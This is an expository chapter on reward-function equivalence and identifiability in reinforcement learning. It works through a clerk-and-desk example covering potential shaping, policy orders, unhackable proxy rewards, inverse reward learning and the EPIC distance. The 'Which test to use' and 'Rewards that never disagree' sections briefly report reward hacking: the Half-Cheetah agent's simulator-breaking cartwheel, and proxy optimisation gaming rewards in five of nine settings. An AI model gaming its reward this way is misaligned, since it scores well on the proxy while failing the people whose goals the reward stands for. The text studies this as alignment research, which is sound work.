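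### S′-redistribution

Under R_ask, asking at Desk pays 1 wherever the clerk ends up. Suppose it instead pays 2 if the clerk moves to Filed and 0 if the clerk stays at Desk. Each outcome has probability ½, so the average is still 1. This change is an *S′-redistribution*, which alters how the reward depends on the next state but keeps its expected value for each state and action:

E[R₁(s,a,S′)] = E[R₂(s,a,S′)] for every s and a,

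where S′ is the random next state. If asking led to Filed nine times in ten, raising the reward for that outcome by 1 would mean lowering the reward for staying by 9.

Averaging the reward over the next state is a special case of S′-redistribution. Every S′-redistribution preserves the expected return of every policy, so always asking is still worth 1.6. But the returns of single trajectories can change a lot. If every ask leaves the clerk at Desk, the return falls from 2 to 0, and if every ask leads straight to Filed, it rises from 4/3 to 8/3, which reverses the ranking of the two trajectories. This might matter to a risk-averse agent, but it doesn't affect expected return.

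Redistribution also preserves the value of every action in every state, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that no other change does. We can use the Bellman equation to recover the average reward for each action from a policy's action values, but not the reward for each possible next state. Redistribution can therefore change the returns of single trajectories without changing action values. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from action values, so two rewards can give equal returns but different action values.

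### What fixes the order of policies

Two reward functions put all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution. This is Skalse and Abate's policy-order theorem, which assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that every state is reachable. Showing that these changes preserve the order is easy, but showing that no others do is harder.

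The proof uses *discounted visit counts*. A policy's visit count for a state and action is the expected number of times it takes that action there, with a visit at step t weighted by γᵗ. For a clerk who always asks, the counts are 1.6 for asking at Desk and 0.4 for steps at Filed. The policy's expected return J is the sum, over all states and actions, of the visit count times the average reward for that state and action.

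Expected return is therefore a linear function of the visit counts. The visit counts of all policies fill a solid region, with no missing directions that a reward could exploit. Imagine the expected return as the height of a sloping plane above this region. If we know which of any two points is higher, we know which way the plane slopes, but not how steep it is or how high it sits. Two rewards with the same policy order must therefore satisfy

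J₁ = aJ₂ + b, with a > 0.

Scaling accounts for a, and a potential at the starting states accounts for b. We can find all the changes that leave every J exactly the same by counting dimensions. The desk example has four state-action pairs, so it has four average rewards. The visit counts fill a two-dimensional region, so J fixes three numbers, a height and two slopes, and leaves one free. A potential that is 0 at Desk also has one free number, its value at Filed. Shaping and redistribution are therefore the only changes that leave every J the same.

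Unlike most rankings, the policy order also determines the relative sizes of the differences in return. If one policy beats a second by three times as much as the second beats a third, the same is true under every reward with the same policy order. This is because the order includes policies that choose actions at random, whose returns fall between those of the other policies.

### An action and a place

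R_ask rewards an action and R_desk rewards being in a place, but in the desk example they have the same policy order. Let N be the discounted number of steps that begin at Desk, so that 2 − N steps begin at Filed. The clerk starts at Desk, and returns there after half of all asks and after every step from Filed. Each return comes one step later, which halves its weight, so

N = 1 + 0.5 × (½ J_ask + 2 − N),

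where J_ask is the visit count for asking at Desk. Solving for N, which is also the expected return under R_desk, gives

J_desk = 4/3 + J_ask/6.

R_file pays for every step from Desk except the asks that leave the clerk there, so

J_file = N − J_ask/2 = 4/3 − J_ask/3.

A policy that does better under R_ask therefore does better under R_desk and worse under R_file. R_file has exactly the reverse policy order.

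The theorem implies that some combination of the three changes turns R_ask into R_desk. We can divide R_ask by 6, shape it with Φ(Desk) = −4/3 and Φ(Filed) = −2/3, and then redistribute the reward for asking.

| Move | R_ask ÷ 6 | After shaping | After redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk, ask, Filed | 1/6 | 7/6 | 1 |
| Desk, ask, Desk | 1/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
| Desk, skip, Filed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Filed, ask or skip, Desk | 0 | 0 | 0 |

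The last column is R_desk. Shaping makes the reward for asking depend on where the clerk ends up, and redistribution averages out that dependence. Skalse and Abate point out that the two changes together can turn one reward of the form r(s,a) into another when neither change could do so alone.

In this office, asking is the only way to stay at Desk, so a clerk who better serves a manager who wants questions asked also better serves one who wants the desk staffed, and vice versa. Someone who thinks of an objective as whatever earns the reward may find this hard to accept, because the two managers seem to want different things. The agreement depends on the dynamics. If asking always led to Filed, R_desk would give every policy the same return, but R_ask would not.

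### Keeping only the best policies

Two reward functions can have the same optimal policies but rank other policies differently. Let R_even give 1 for asking in either state, and let R_uneven give 1 for asking at Desk and 3 for asking at Filed.

| Policy | R_even | R_uneven |
|---|---|---|
| Ask in both states | 2 | 2.8 |
| Ask only at Desk | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Ask only at Filed | 0.67 | 2 |
| Never ask | 0 | 0 |

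Asking in both states is the only optimal policy under either reward, but the two policies in the middle change places.

The changes that preserve optimal policies are *optimality-preserving transformations*. R₂ is such a transformation of R₁ if there is a function Ψ that gives each state a number, such that for every state s and action a

E[R₂(s,a,S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a is optimal in s under R₁.

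The function Ψ is the optimal value function of the new reward, R₂. The left side is an action's immediate reward plus the discounted Ψ of the state it leads to. This sum never exceeds Ψ(s), and it equals Ψ(s) for at least one action, so Ψ(s) is its maximum over all actions. This is the Bellman equation for optimal values, which has only one solution. The actions that reach the maximum are optimal under R₂, and by the definition they are also the optimal actions under R₁. Conversely, if two rewards have the same optimal actions, the second reward's optimal value function can serve as Ψ.

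For R_uneven, Ψ is 2.8 at Desk and 4.4 at Filed. Asking at Desk gives 1 + 0.5 × 3.6 = 2.8, which equals Ψ(Desk), while skipping gives 0.5 × 4.4 = 2.2. At Filed, asking gives 3 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 4.4 and skipping gives 1.4.

The definition can also be used to construct a reward function with the same optimal policies. One can choose any Ψ, then set the average rewards so that the optimal actions reach Ψ and all other actions fall short of it. Suppose we start from R_even and choose Ψ(Desk) = 10 and Ψ(Filed) = 0. The average reward for asking must then be 7.5 at Desk and −5 at Filed, while the average reward for skipping can be anything below 10 at Desk and anything below −5 at Filed. If skipping has a reward of 9 at Desk, its immediate reward is higher, but asking is still better because it may keep the clerk in the more valuable state.

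This criterion sorts rewards very coarsely. In each state of the desk example, the optimal actions can be ask, skip or both, so there are only nine classes, compared with infinitely many policy orders.

### Which test to use

A designer who will deploy only an optimal policy could replace R_even with R_uneven without losing anything, so requiring the same policy order would rule out R_uneven for no benefit. Such a designer may not even need the two reward functions to have the same set of optimal policies. R_ask and R_even have different sets, because R_ask doesn't reward either action at Filed. But the optimal policy under R_even is also optimal under R_ask, so R_even can replace R_ask, though not the other way around.

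The ranking of policies matters when training ends before reaching the best policy. Suppose an agent trained on R_uneven has learned to ask only at Desk, and then switches to asking only at Filed. Its return rises from 1.6 to 2, and the training looks successful. Under R_even, the same switch reduces the return from 1.6 to 0.67.

It is also hard to predict which policies training will pass through. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) cites Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task in which an agent discovered a cartwheeling motion that beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. Someone who checks a reward only against the policies seen so far could miss a change like this.

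On the other hand, the policy order is sensitive to differences that may not matter. If R_even gave 1.001 instead of 1 for asking at Filed, its policy order would change, because some pairs of almost equally good policies would swap places. Its optimal policy would stay the same for any reward between 0 and 6 for that action. A numerical distance between the original and changed rewards can be small, but an equivalence relation only classifies them as equivalent or not.

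Equal returns matter when someone uses the return itself, for example to compare it with the cost of running the agent. For a fixed environment and an agent that learns imperfectly, the ranking of policies seems the best default, because it does not depend on units or shaping but still determines whether any change of policy is an improvement.

### Rewards that never disagree

A designer might hope for something between the same policy order and the same optimal policies, such as a simpler reward that may miss some differences between policies but never reverses the order of two. Skalse, Howe and colleagues study whether this is possible. They call two rewards *hackable* if some policy has a higher expected return than another under the first reward but a lower one under the second. Otherwise the pair is *unhackable*. One reward in an unhackable pair may score two policies equally where the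 other doesn't.

In one example, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. A proxy reward, which the robot optimizes in place of the true reward, is unhackable if it gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the third room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the true reward is 1 for the attic and 2 for the others.

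The robot in this example has only eight options, but Skalse, Howe and colleagues consider all policies, including those that act at random. They prove that if two rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders, then either both rewards rank all policies the same way or at least one of them gives every policy the same expected return.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, call a reward *trivial* if it gives every policy the same expected return, and note that it need not be constant. In the desk example, a reward of 1 for asking at Desk and 6 for each step begun at Filed gives every policy an expected return of 4. A trivial reward forms an unhackable pair with every other reward, including two that rank policies in opposite orders, so unhackability is not an equivalence relation.

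R_ask is R_even without the reward for asking at Filed. The two rewards never rank any two of the four deterministic policies in opposite orders, but they can when the clerk acts at random. Suppose the clerk tosses a biased coin once at the start, then asks everywhere with probability 0.9 and never asks with probability 0.1. The expected return is 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44 under R_ask and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 under R_even. Asking only at Desk returns 1.6 under both, so it is better than the coin toss under R_ask and worse under R_even.

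This argument works in general. If two nontrivial rewards never disagree, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. For any other policy, some mixture of the best and the worst is equally good under the first reward, and some mixture is equally good under the second. If these two mixtures differ, a mixture between them is better than the policy under one reward and worse under the other, so the rewards disagree. The two mixtures must therefore be the same for every policy, which means both rewards rank policies in the same order.

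Ordinary policies choose actions based only on the current state, so a policy that remembers a coin toss isn't one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues therefore prove the result separately for ordinary policies, using the solid region of visit counts. In the desk example, a clerk who asks nine times in ten at Desk and always at Filed shows the same conflict, with about 1.41 under R_ask and 1.84 under R_even. The result still holds when only near-optimal or only almost deterministic policies are considered, because these sets also contain solid regions.

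The original paper states that any finite set of policies with at least two different visit counts allows a nontrivial pair of rewards that is unhackable but not equivalent. This is false for a set of exactly two policies, because two nontrivial rewards either rank the policies the same way, which makes the rewards equivalent, or in opposite orders, which makes them hackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version, which requires that the visit counts not all lie on one line.

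Skalse, Howe and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task will almost inevitably conflict somewhere with a reward that captures everything people care about. This follows from their definition, which they concede may be too strict. It counts a conflict even if training would never find the policies involved, or if the policy with the low proxy reward is good only by accident. For example, they note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing a flawed proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

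A narrower guarantee may be enough in practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the same definition to only two policies, a reference policy and the optimal policy for the repaired reward. If the repaired and true rewards are unhackable with respect to these two policies, and the optimal policy scores strictly higher than the reference policy under the repaired reward, then it scores at least as high as the reference policy under the true reward.

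## What behaviour reveals about the reward behind it

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) credits Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell with introducing the problem in 2000. Ng and Russell intended it for modelling how people and animals learn, and for supplying a reward for an agent that has to succeed at some task.

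Suppose a clerk always asks at Desk, and we assume only that the clerk's policy is optimal. R_ask explains this behaviour, and so does a reward of 0 for everything, because every policy then has the same return and is therefore optimal. The zero reward would explain a clerk who never asks just as well. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the rewards that fit the data the *feasible set*. If we assume only optimality, this set contains the zero reward whatever the demonstrator does.

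Watching the clerk for longer doesn't help, because even unlimited data narrow the reward only to a class of reward functions. This limit is called *partial identifiability*. The size of the class depends on the kind of data and on how we assume the demonstrator's choices depend on the reward. The table gives the classes that Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues derived for one fixed environment with known transition probabilities and unlimited data.

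| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Any optimality-preserving transformation |
| A Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy policy | Potential shaping; S′-redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state; any change to unreachable transitions |
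| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Any change to impossible transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons | Positive scaling, and sometimes much more |

### Perfect and imperfect demonstrators

The first row adds the assumption that the demonstrator uses every optimal action, which rules out the zero reward in most cases. A clerk who never skips at Desk must then consider skipping worse. With this assumption, unlimited data show exactly which actions are optimal in each state, but nothing else. A clerk who always asks at Desk and uses both actions at Filed might have the reward R_ask, R_desk or 1,000 times R_ask.

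An observer who sees only trajectories learns even less, because an optimal demonstrator may never enter some states. The rewards in those states can vary widely, but if they were too high, entering would become optimal unless a penalty for entering offset them.

A demonstrator who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about the reward. A *Boltzmann-rational* demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)), where Q is the optimal action value and a higher β means fewer mistakes. Under R_ask, the optimal action values at Desk are 1.6 for asking and 0.4 for skipping. With β = 1, the clerk asks e^1.2 ≈ 3.3 times as often as they skip, or 77% of the time. An observer can recover the gap of 1.2 between the two values by taking the natural logarithm of 3.3.

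A Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. The policy determines the advantage of every action, because the most frequent action in a state has an advantage of 0 and each other action's advantage is lower by the logarithm of the frequency ratio, divided by β. Shaping a reward with its own optimal value function makes its average over next states equal to these advantages. Two rewards with the same Boltzmann-rational policy therefore give the same advantages, so shaping and redistribution can turn one into the other.

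These are two of the three changes that preserve the policy order. An observer who knows β can therefore rank all policies, including many that the clerk would almost never follow. The third change, scaling, is visible in the error rate. Doubling R_ask makes the clerk ask 92% of the time instead of 77%. If β is unknown, the observer can't tell a clerk with twice the reward from one who is twice as careful, but the ranking of policies is the same either way.

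### The maximum-entropy demonstrator

A Boltzmann-rational clerk makes mistakes but, as Rawat and Rust point out, values each action as if no more mistakes would follow. A *maximum-entropy* demonstrator takes its own randomness into account. At every step it receives the reward plus a bonus equal to the *entropy* of its choice,

H = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s),

which is largest when all actions are equally likely. The weight on the bonus is 1 here. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, note that this is only a choice of units, because behaviour can't separate the weight from the scale of the reward.

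Let V(s) be the highest expected total from state s, bonuses included, and let

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(S′)].

In each state the demonstrator picks the probabilities that maximize Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a) + H. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, which requires Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) to be the same number for every action. Averaging this number over the actions gives the maximum itself, which is V(s). So

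log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

The policy therefore depends on the action values only through their differences within a state. Adding any number c(s) to all the action values in state s raises V(s) by c(s) and leaves the policy alone. The reward that produces these shifted values is

r(s,a) + c(s) − γE[c(S′)],

which is potential shaping with Φ = −c, averaged over the next state.

No other change to r(s,a) preserves the policy. Combining the two equations above gives

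r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(S′)],

so every reward that produces π has this form, each with its own V. The difference between two such rewards is again a shaping term, with c equal to the difference between their value functions. (If rewards can depend on the next state, redistribution is also possible.)

Setting V to zero in the last equation leaves r(s,a) = log π(a|s). The logarithm of the policy is therefore itself one of the rewards that explain the policy. For a maximum-entropy clerk with the reward R_ask, V is about 2.33 at Desk and 1.86 at Filed, which gives these numbers:

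| State and action | Probability | R_ask | Log of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk, ask | 0.754 | 1 | −0.28 |
| Desk, skip | 0.246 | 0 | −1.40 |
| Filed, ask or skip | 0.5 each | 0 | −0.69 |

The last column penalizes every action the clerk takes, with larger penalties for rarer actions. A maximum-entropy agent trained on this column would behave exactly like the clerk, and the column ranks all policies in the same order as R_ask does. It therefore contains information about what the clerk wants, though it may look like only a description of the clerk's habits.

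### The same result in economics

Economists identified this class of rewards first, using a different approach. In *dynamic discrete choice*, a person repeatedly chooses among a few options, and each choice affects later ones. John Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines is a well-known early example. The person always picks the best option, but part of each option's payoff is a random shock that only the person sees, so the choices look random to the researcher.

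If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), the choice probabilities are exactly those of a maximum-entropy agent. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models have the same action values and the same policy when the shocks average zero and have unit scale. The entropy bonus replaces the shock the person can expect from the action they choose. The two models therefore cannot be distinguished from any record of states and actions. Rawat and Rust prefer the economists' interpretation because they see no clear reason why people would care about the entropy of their own behaviour.

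Kang credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with showing in 2002 that, in the discrete-choice model, two rewards give the same choice probabilities only if they differ by a potential. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch stated the corresponding result for maximum-entropy agents in 2021.

Counting the unknowns makes the result plausible. A reward r(s,a) has four entries, but the clerk's policy has only two free probabilities, one in each state. The two numbers the policy leaves undetermined are the potentials of Desk and Filed.

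### Comparing trajectories

Instead of watching a demonstrator, we can show a judge two trajectories and ask which is better. A common model assumes that the judge prefers the first with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(G₁ − G₂))),

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns. (The same model is standard in training language models from human preferences, which a later section covers.) Under R_ask, a run in which every ask leaves the clerk at Desk returns 2, and one in which every ask leads to Filed returns 4/3. With β = 1, the judge prefers the first run 66% of the time.

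The log-odds of preferring one trajectory to another are β times the difference in their returns, so unlimited comparisons determine every return up to a constant added to all of them. The reward is therefore as ambiguous as it would be if we knew the returns exactly, except that the starting states can also share a nonzero potential.

Comparisons can therefore detect S′-redistribution, which a demonstrator's choices never reveal. The previous section's redistribution of R_ask, which rewarded only asks that led to Filed, changed the returns of these two runs to 0 and 8/3. The clerk would behave as before, but the judge would now prefer the second run 94% of the time.

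Comparing *fragments*, which are pieces of trajectories of any length, reveals still more. The judge can compare a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is 0. A judge who prefers one ask at Desk to nothing 73% of the time must assign it a reward of about 1, because log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1. Noisy comparisons of fragments therefore determine the reward for every possible transition, including any change made by shaping. It is generous to assume that a person can make these comparisons, since it is hard to say what they would be judging when comparing one step of a task with no step at all.

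### Why errors help

A judge who never errs reveals less about the reward than a noisy one. Such a judge always prefers the first of the two runs above and would still do so if the rewards were twice as large, so these choices show only which run has the higher reward. Doubling the rewards would raise the noisy judge's preference for the first run from 66% to 79%, so we can also infer the size of the difference from how often that judge errs.

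The missing sizes can change which choice is best. In the previous section, a safe return of 2 beat an even chance of 3 or 0, but raising the 3 to 5 made the gamble worth taking. A noisy judge prefers 3 to 2 about 73% of the time and 5 to 2 about 95% of the time. A perfect judge always prefers the larger return in both cases, so we can't use its answers to decide whether to gamble.

How much a perfect judge's comparisons reveal about the reward depends on the environment. If every episode has only one rewarded step, they reveal only the order of the rewards and which are positive. With longer fragments, the judge compares sums of rewards, which can reveal the rewards' relative sizes. In some environments, comparing all possible fragments determines everything about the reward except its scale and its values on impossible transitions. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues do not fully characterise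 what noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories reveal, but they list changes to the reward that such comparisons always miss.

How much noise helps depends on its exact form. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues stress that learning from noise requires asking about each pair many times, and that many other kinds of noise don't carry the same information. A judge who picks the wrong trajectory one time in ten, whatever the difference in reward, reveals only the order of the trajectories. A judge who makes no mistakes can also reveal the sizes of the differences if the questions are about gambles, as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. A researcher who can't trust the noise model might therefore do better to ask about gambles.

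### Matching data to a use

Whether ambiguity is a problem depends on how we plan to use the reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues treat a data source as a rule that turns a reward into data, and a use as a rule that turns a reward into an answer. The data are enough for a given use exactly when any two rewards that would produce the same data also give the same answer.

Unlimited demonstrations from the maximum-entropy clerk, for example, are enough for some questions but not others:

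- They show that asking is the best action at Desk, because shaping and redistribution preserve optimal policies.
- They show that always asking is worth 1.6 more than never asking, because shaping shifts both values equally.
- They don't show that always asking is worth 1.6 in itself, because a potential at Desk can change that number to anything.
- They don't show whether the clerk enjoys asking or only the answers that lead to Filed, because redistribution can move the reward from one to the other.

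To suffice for a use, the data must group rewards at least as finely as the use does. These groupings form a *lattice*, meaning that any two have a coarsest grouping finer than both and a finest grouping coarser than both. If a path leads down the lattice from a data source to a use, the data suffice for that use.

The lattice also shows some limits in advance. For example, action values don't change under redistribution, so nothing computed from them can detect it. Optimal behaviour is near the bottom of the lattice, so most sources are enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment. Noiseless comparisons are the notable exception, as the gamble shows.

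Combining two data sources narrows down the reward further than either does alone when each rules out some reward functions that the other allows. But in a fixed environment, most sources leave similar ambiguities about the reward, so Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues expect data from several environments to help more, as a later section discusses.

### Answering a question without choosing a reward

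If every reward that explains the behaviour gives the same answer to a question, we can answer it without finding the true reward. Van der Laan and colleagues use the log-policy in place of the true reward. The two differ only by a shaping term, so the log-policy gives the correct differences in value between policies.

Suppose the office is considering a ban on questions and wants to know how much expected return the clerk would lose, but nobody knows the clerk's reward. With the log-policy as the reward, the clerk's present behaviour has an expected return of −1.18 and never asking has −2.33, so the ban would lower the clerk's expected return by 1.15. Under R_ask the two values are 1.15 and 0, which gives the same difference.

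In practice, researchers have to estimate the policy from a limited number of observations. Van der Laan and colleagues estimate the action probabilities with a flexible machine-learning method, then correct for the error this introduces. Under their conditions, which include a minimum probability for every action, the result has valid confidence intervals and the smallest large-sample variance that their statistical model allows. The comparison also has to use the demonstrator's own discount factor and transition probabilities, since rewards in the class generally give different results under others.

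*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that choosing the policy that makes the observed actions most likely is equivalent to a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning in which each candidate reward is a log-policy multiplied by the weight on entropy. So plain imitation is a kind of reward learning, but working with explicit rewards lets a researcher build in assumptions, such as that the reward depends on only a few features.

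### Choosing one reward from the class

Some uses require a single reward. Economists usually declare one action in each state to be an *anchor* with a known reward. Suppose we assume that skipping always pays 0. Applying the equation for r(s,a) to skipping gives

V(Desk) = 0.5 V(Filed) − log 0.246

V(Filed) = 0.5 V(Desk) − log 0.5,

and the solution is 2.33 and 1.86, the values found earlier. The same equation applied to asking gives −0.28 + 2.33 − 0.5 × 2.09 = 1, where 2.09 is the average of the two values. The method recovers R_ask exactly.

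If the anchor is wrong, the inferred reward will be wrong too. Suppose the clerk's true reward is R_desk, so the reward for skipping at Desk is 1, not 0. An analyst who assumes 0 will infer a reward of 1/6 for each question and nothing for being at Desk. This reward fits the clerk's behaviour perfectly, so the analyst can't detect the mistake from the data. Rawat and Rust warn that such a mistake can also lead to wrong predictions about behaviour after a change. Van der Laan and colleagues generalize the anchor by fixing the average reward in each state under some reference policy, which is useful when a researcher has recorded rewards for that policy but not for any single action.

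Another approach is to prefer simple rewards. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study tasks of fixed length in which the reward may change over time. This increases the ambiguity, because the potential can also change at every step. They give an algorithm that finds exactly the reward that changes least often, by starting from the last step and extending each constant stretch backwards as far as possible. They also search for rewards built from as few features as possible. A simple reward is easier to interpret, but its simplicity is evidence that the demonstrator holds it only if there is some reason to expect the demonstrator's preferences to be simple.

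Lazzati and Metelli object that the lattice test is only qualitative. It can show that the data are insufficient, but not how much harm the ambiguity could do. They propose giving the answer with the smallest worst-case error over all rewards in the feasible set.

In their demonstration, a simulated person called Alice assigns values to a ball, a square and a triangle on a three-lane road. The learner has to estimate how much Alice prefers driving right to driving left from six pieces of feedback. Rewards that fit the feedback give answers from −0.62 to 1.02. Choosing the midpoint, 0.20, limits the error to 0.82, whereas picking an arbitrary reward that fits the feedback could lead to an error of 1.64. The true value was 0.39. Because the range includes zero, the feedback isn't enough to determine which way Alice prefers to drive.

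### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

All of these results assume that we know how the demonstrator turns a reward into behaviour, but people are not exactly optimal, Boltzmann-rational or entropy-maximizing. Skalse and Abate (2024) ask how wrong the inferred reward can be when the assumed model is slightly off. They measure the error with a distance that is 0 when two rewards rank policies the same way and is never more than 1.

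A wrong β does no harm by this measure, because it only rescales the inferred reward. But a wrong discount factor can cause a large error. If it differs at all from the true one, and actions have any effect on the next state, the distance can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5. The same is true of wrong transition probabilities.

The reason is that a potential can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the clerk's discount factor is 0.5 and an analyst assumes it is 0.49. The analyst's method may return a reward of about 1 for asking, shaped with a potential of −1,000 at Filed. This reward fits the clerk's behaviour under the assumed discount factor. Under the true one, the shaping leaves an extra reward of (0.49 − 0.5) × (−1,000) = 10 for every move to Filed, which makes never asking the best policy.

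Wrong transition probabilities have a similar effect through redistribution. If the analyst believes asking leads to Filed 51% of the time, rewards of 491 for reaching Filed and −509 for staying at Desk average 1. With the true probability of 50%, they average −9.

These are worst cases, and an analyst would probably distrust a reward of 491 for filing a paper. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the candidate rewards might avoid some of the trouble. It does in the desk example, where if the maximum-entropy analyst fixes the reward for skipping at 0, assuming a discount factor of 0.49 gives a reward of 1.002 for asking, and even assuming 0.9 gives 0.95. The theorems therefore seem to show that it is unsafe to accept whichever member of the class an algorithm happens to return, not that every inference from behaviour fails. But the restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies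 it.

Small errors in the observed policy are also dangerous. A Boltzmann-rational clerk with β = 1 asks 50.3% of the time under 0.01 × R_ask and 49.8% of the time under −0.01 × R_ask. A slight bias in the data could lead an analyst to confuse the two, and an agent that optimized the wrong one would follow the worst policy instead of the best. Excluding small rewards doesn't solve this, because adding a large shaping term makes the rewards larger without changing the behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove that any model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward has this weakness.

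More demonstrations don't correct a wrong model. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers rewards that are weighted sums of known features. It proves that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n with n demonstrations, even if no such reward explains the demonstrator's behaviour. But the error is measured from the best-fitting weights and counts only differences that affect the fit, so an analyst with a wrong model may quickly become confident in the wrong reward.

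Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that the demonstrator's model and reward cannot be learned together from behaviour alone, even with a preference for simple explanations. A clerk who always asks may be maximizing R_ask or minimizing −R_ask, and the behaviour is equally consistent with both. The clerk may also ask out of habit and have no preference, so the zero reward again fits the behaviour.

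Either the reward or the model of the demonstrator has to be fixed by something other than the behaviour. Usually it is the model, but it can be the reward. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumes a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. By also restricting the form of the players' beliefs, the researchers could use the direction of each serve to infer how the players thought it affected their chances of winning.

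## Measuring the distance between two rewards

A learned reward almost never matches the true one exactly, so it would help to know how far apart the two are.

The plain distance between two reward tables is the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries. It is as misleading in the desk example as it was for εR and −εR. Each table has eight entries, one for each combination of state, action and next state, including three combinations that can't happen. R_ask and R_desk differ by 1 in two entries, so the distance between them is √2. R_file and R_even, which rewards asking in both states, are also √2 from R_ask. Yet R_desk ranks all policies exactly as R_ask does, R_file ranks them in reverse, and R_even's ranking falls in between.

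Another option is to train an agent on the learned reward and score its behaviour under the true one. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) calls this the rollout method and objects to it on several grounds. Training takes a lot of compute, and if the agent does badly, the cause may be the training rather than the reward. Even if the agent does well, the reward may be wrong in ways that this environment doesn't expose. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent goes to A under either reward. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent trained on the learned reward goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

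### Canonicalize, normalize, measure

The main alternatives compare the rewards directly, in three steps:

1. *Canonicalize.* Replace each reward by one fixed representative of its class, so that shaped versions of the same reward become identical.
2. *Normalize.* Divide by the size of the result, so that doubling a reward has no effect.
3. *Measure* the distance between the two results.

This gives a *pseudometric*. It is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, like an ordinary distance, but two different rewards can be at distance 0.

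Searching both classes for their two closest members would always give a distance of 0, because scaling can shrink any reward, so every class contains rewards arbitrarily close to zero. Gleave and colleagues tried a version that searches only one class and corrects for scale. In a task where a point moves along a line, it took 31 hours to compute and gave a distance of 0.58 between two equivalent rewards. A rough version of their own method took 17 seconds.

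### EPIC

That method is *EPIC* (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It canonicalizes a reward R as

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)],

where S and S′ are independent draws from a fixed distribution over states and A is a draw from a fixed distribution over actions.

Let m(s) be the average reward for a step from s under these draws. The formula adds γm(s′) − m(s) and subtracts a constant, so it is potential shaping with m as the potential. If someone has already shaped R with a potential Φ, each m(s) is lower by Φ(s), apart from a constant, so the new shaping cancels the old.

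The last two steps use the correlation ρ between the canonicalized rewards over a chosen distribution of moves, the *coverage distribution*. The EPIC distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2),

which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for perfectly opposed ones. A correlation ignores positive scaling and added constants. EPIC therefore removes scaling and potential shaping, and its formula contains no transition probabilities.

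With uniform distributions throughout, R_ask has m(Desk) = ½ and m(Filed) = 0, and the overall average is ¼. An ask that leaves the clerk at Desk becomes 1 + 0.25 − 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.625. The other entries follow in the same way:

| Move | R_ask | R_desk | R_file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk, ask, Desk | 0.625 | 0.25 | −0.375 |
| Desk, ask, Filed | 0.375 | −0.25 | 0.375 |
| Desk, skip, Desk (impossible) | −0.375 | 0.25 | −0.375 |
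| Desk, skip, Filed | −0.625 | −0.25 | 0.375 |
| Filed, ask or skip, Desk | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Filed, ask or skip, Filed (impossible) | −0.125 | −0.25 | −0.125 |

The correlation with R_ask is 1/3 for R_desk and −0.149 for R_file, so the EPIC distances are 0.577 and 0.758.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a task in which a point has to get around a wall to a goal. They learned four rewards from simulated data and trained agents on each. The two rewards closest to the true reward, at distances of 0.036 and 0.069, produced agents with returns of about −5.5, close to the −5.2 of an agent trained on the true reward. The other two, at 0.57 and 0.78, led to returns of −27 and −31. The same split appeared when the experimenters moved the wall, although they had computed the distances before the move.

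### DARD

EPIC averages over all pairs of states, including pairs that no action connects. Suppose we change R_ask so that it gives a reward of 10 whenever a skip leaves the clerk at Desk. This never happens, so the change doesn't affect any policy's return. But the EPIC distance between the two versions is 0.776, which is more than the distance from R_ask to its opposite, R_file.

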